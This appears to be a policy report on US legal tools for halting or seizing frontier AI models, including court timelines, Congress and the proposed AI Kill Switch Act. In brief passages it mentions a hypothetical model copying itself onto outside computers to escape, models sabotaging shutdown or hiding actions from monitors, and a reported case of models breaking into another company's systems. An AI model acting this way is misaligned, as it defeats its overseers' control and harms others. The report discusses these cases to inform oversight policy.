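A common measure of AI progress is a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months, or about 122 days. Over 55 days, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2<sup>55/122</sup>, or about 1.4, so a ten-hour horizon would become almost 14 hours.

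| Episode | Period measured | Days | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | Letter to withdrawal, with no court ruling | 18 | 1.1 times |
| Anthropic supply chain case | Hegseth's announcement to the first injunction ruling | 27 | 1.2 times |
| Steel seizure | Seizure to the Supreme Court's ruling | 55 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic supply chain case | Hegseth's announcement to the district court's main ruling | 181 | 2.8 times |

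Anthropic sued ten days after Hegseth's announcement, and the district judge suspended the measures 17 days after that. Courts can decide quickly whether to grant temporary relief, but final rulings take much longer.

The growth factors assume that the recent trend continues. They describe the best models across the industry, not one lab, and a model that can handle tasks 1.4 times as long is not necessarily 1.4 times as useful or dangerous. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If officials halt a lab completely, its models may not improve at all while its competitors' do. Comparing the delay with the hypothetical lab's six-month lead may be more helpful. Competitors that kept working at their usual pace could close about 10% of that lead in 18 days and 30% in 55.

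### Getting the weights back

A judge who rules for the lab can end a halt with one order. Fable returned the day after Commerce withdrew its controls. The lab would have lost time and perhaps some customers, but it would still have its model and could continue its research.

A copy of the weights is much harder to take back. A judge could order the Pentagon to stop using its copy and delete it. But outsiders would struggle to check every classified network, and officials would still know what they had learned from testing the model. They might also have used its answers to train another model, and it is unclear whether the judge could order that model deleted too.

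The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992). The Internal Revenue Service had obtained recordings of conversations between church officials and their lawyers while the church was appealing the order to hand them over. The Court held that the appeal could continue because a judge could still order the government to return or destroy its copies. It recognized that this would be only a partial remedy, since officials already had the information.

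The lab would have a strong reason to seek a ruling before delivering anything. A judge could compromise by having a neutral custodian hold an encrypted copy until the hearing, so the lab couldn't delete the model and the Pentagon couldn't run it. That would not satisfy officials who needed the model immediately to stop an attack.

Blocking an order can also cause irreversible harm. If a model really were copying itself onto outside computers, a two-week restraining order might give it time to escape. A judge would have less reason to fear this if the lab had agreed to stop the model and was objecting only to handing over its weights.

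### What Congress can do

Congress has the most leverage over powers that expire. The Defense Production Act's main powers will lapse on December 11 if either chamber refuses to renew them, and the president cannot veto that refusal. IEEPA and the 2018 export law have no such deadline, and Congress would have to override a veto to end an IEEPA emergency against the president's wishes.

Overriding a veto remains difficult after the November 2026 elections. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reported that Democrats would have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

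Congress could also bar agencies from spending money to enforce an order. It would probably attach that ban to a bill the president needed, such as one funding the government or the military. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) noted that government funding and several other programs all expire on December 11, which gives members opportunities to bargain. But a ban would not undo an earlier transfer of weights, and the lab might lose much of its lead before Congress agreed on one.

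Congressional committees can act without the president's signature. Wiblin suggested that they require company staff to testify under oath about unreleased models and the computing power used to train them. They could also question officials under oath about an emergency order, but a hearing would not suspend the order.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Existing laws fit AI emergencies poorly, so some lawmakers want to create a power specifically for such emergencies. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop their models, and it would let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to use it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explained that officials would not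 control a switch themselves.

The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident would qualify if a model sabotaged a lawful shutdown instruction, hid its capabilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursued a goal its developer did not intend. It would also qualify if unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing would be exempt.

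The order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit for review. The bill sets no expiration date for an order and no deadline for the court to rule. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day after notice and a hearing, and the Attorney General could sue to enforce it.

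As written, the bill would probably not reach the hypothetical lab's best model, because it covers companies that make an AI system available to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The lab keeps this model for its own research. The Secretary could change these definitions by regulation. A six-month lead also would not count as an incident under the bill, which does not list stopping a training run among the actions officials could order. The bill would require a company under an order to preserve its weights, but not to hand them over.

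In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it very unlikely that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also worried that companies would meet the federal standard and then stop competing on safety. His first objection applies most strongly to attacks that last minutes, but an order could still be useful against a model that kept causing damage for days after its developer refused to stop it.

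Reason also described concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into another company's systems, but the bill's text is dated July 13, before that disclosure. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) raised a more basic objection, that lawmakers had not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The bill specifies who would use it, but phrases such as "another high-stakes context" leave officials considerable discretion over when.

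In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill before the end of the year, according to a post on his website, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, members will have to reintroduce it. Wiblin saw signs that kill switches might attract enough bipartisan support to override a veto.

### Deadlines and limits

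Rasser proposed a shorter-lived and more closely supervised power. An independent agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim about a dangerous model and could then issue a temporary order. It would need independent validation and a written finding within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The government would have the burden of proof, and courts could review the result. The response could range from a software fix and monitoring for a minor jailbreak to an emergency restriction for a severe threat.

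He argued that 72 hours would be enough because the agency would be testing one claim about a model it had examined before release. That may be enough time for a jailbreak like the one Amazon found in Fable, but it is less likely to be enough for an unreleased model that no official had seen. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he wanted to use as the agency's technical base, also had only about 30 staff. His 30-day limit would not by itself have shortened the 18-day shutdown in June, though the initial check might have led to a narrower order.

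Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to set standards and a process for restricting frontier models. He noted that Amodei had called for a similar power in an essay published days before the June order. Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed limits on emergency powers, mainly those of state governors. Officials would rely on objective findings, such as a report by technical experts independent of the company involved. An emergency declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it. Each renewal would need new evidence and another vote, and legislatures would exclude sweeping measures such as commandeering private property. Cato cited the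 COVID-19 pandemic, after which Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days without legislative approval.

If Cato's approval rule applied to the federal government, a president would need a majority in both chambers to continue an emergency, whereas opponents now need two-thirds of both to end one over his veto. The president could still act in the first hours, and a 14-day limit would have expired before the first ruling in either Anthropic case. But he could do a great deal in 14 days, including copying a lab's weights, so the ban on commandeering property would matter more to the lab than the time limit.
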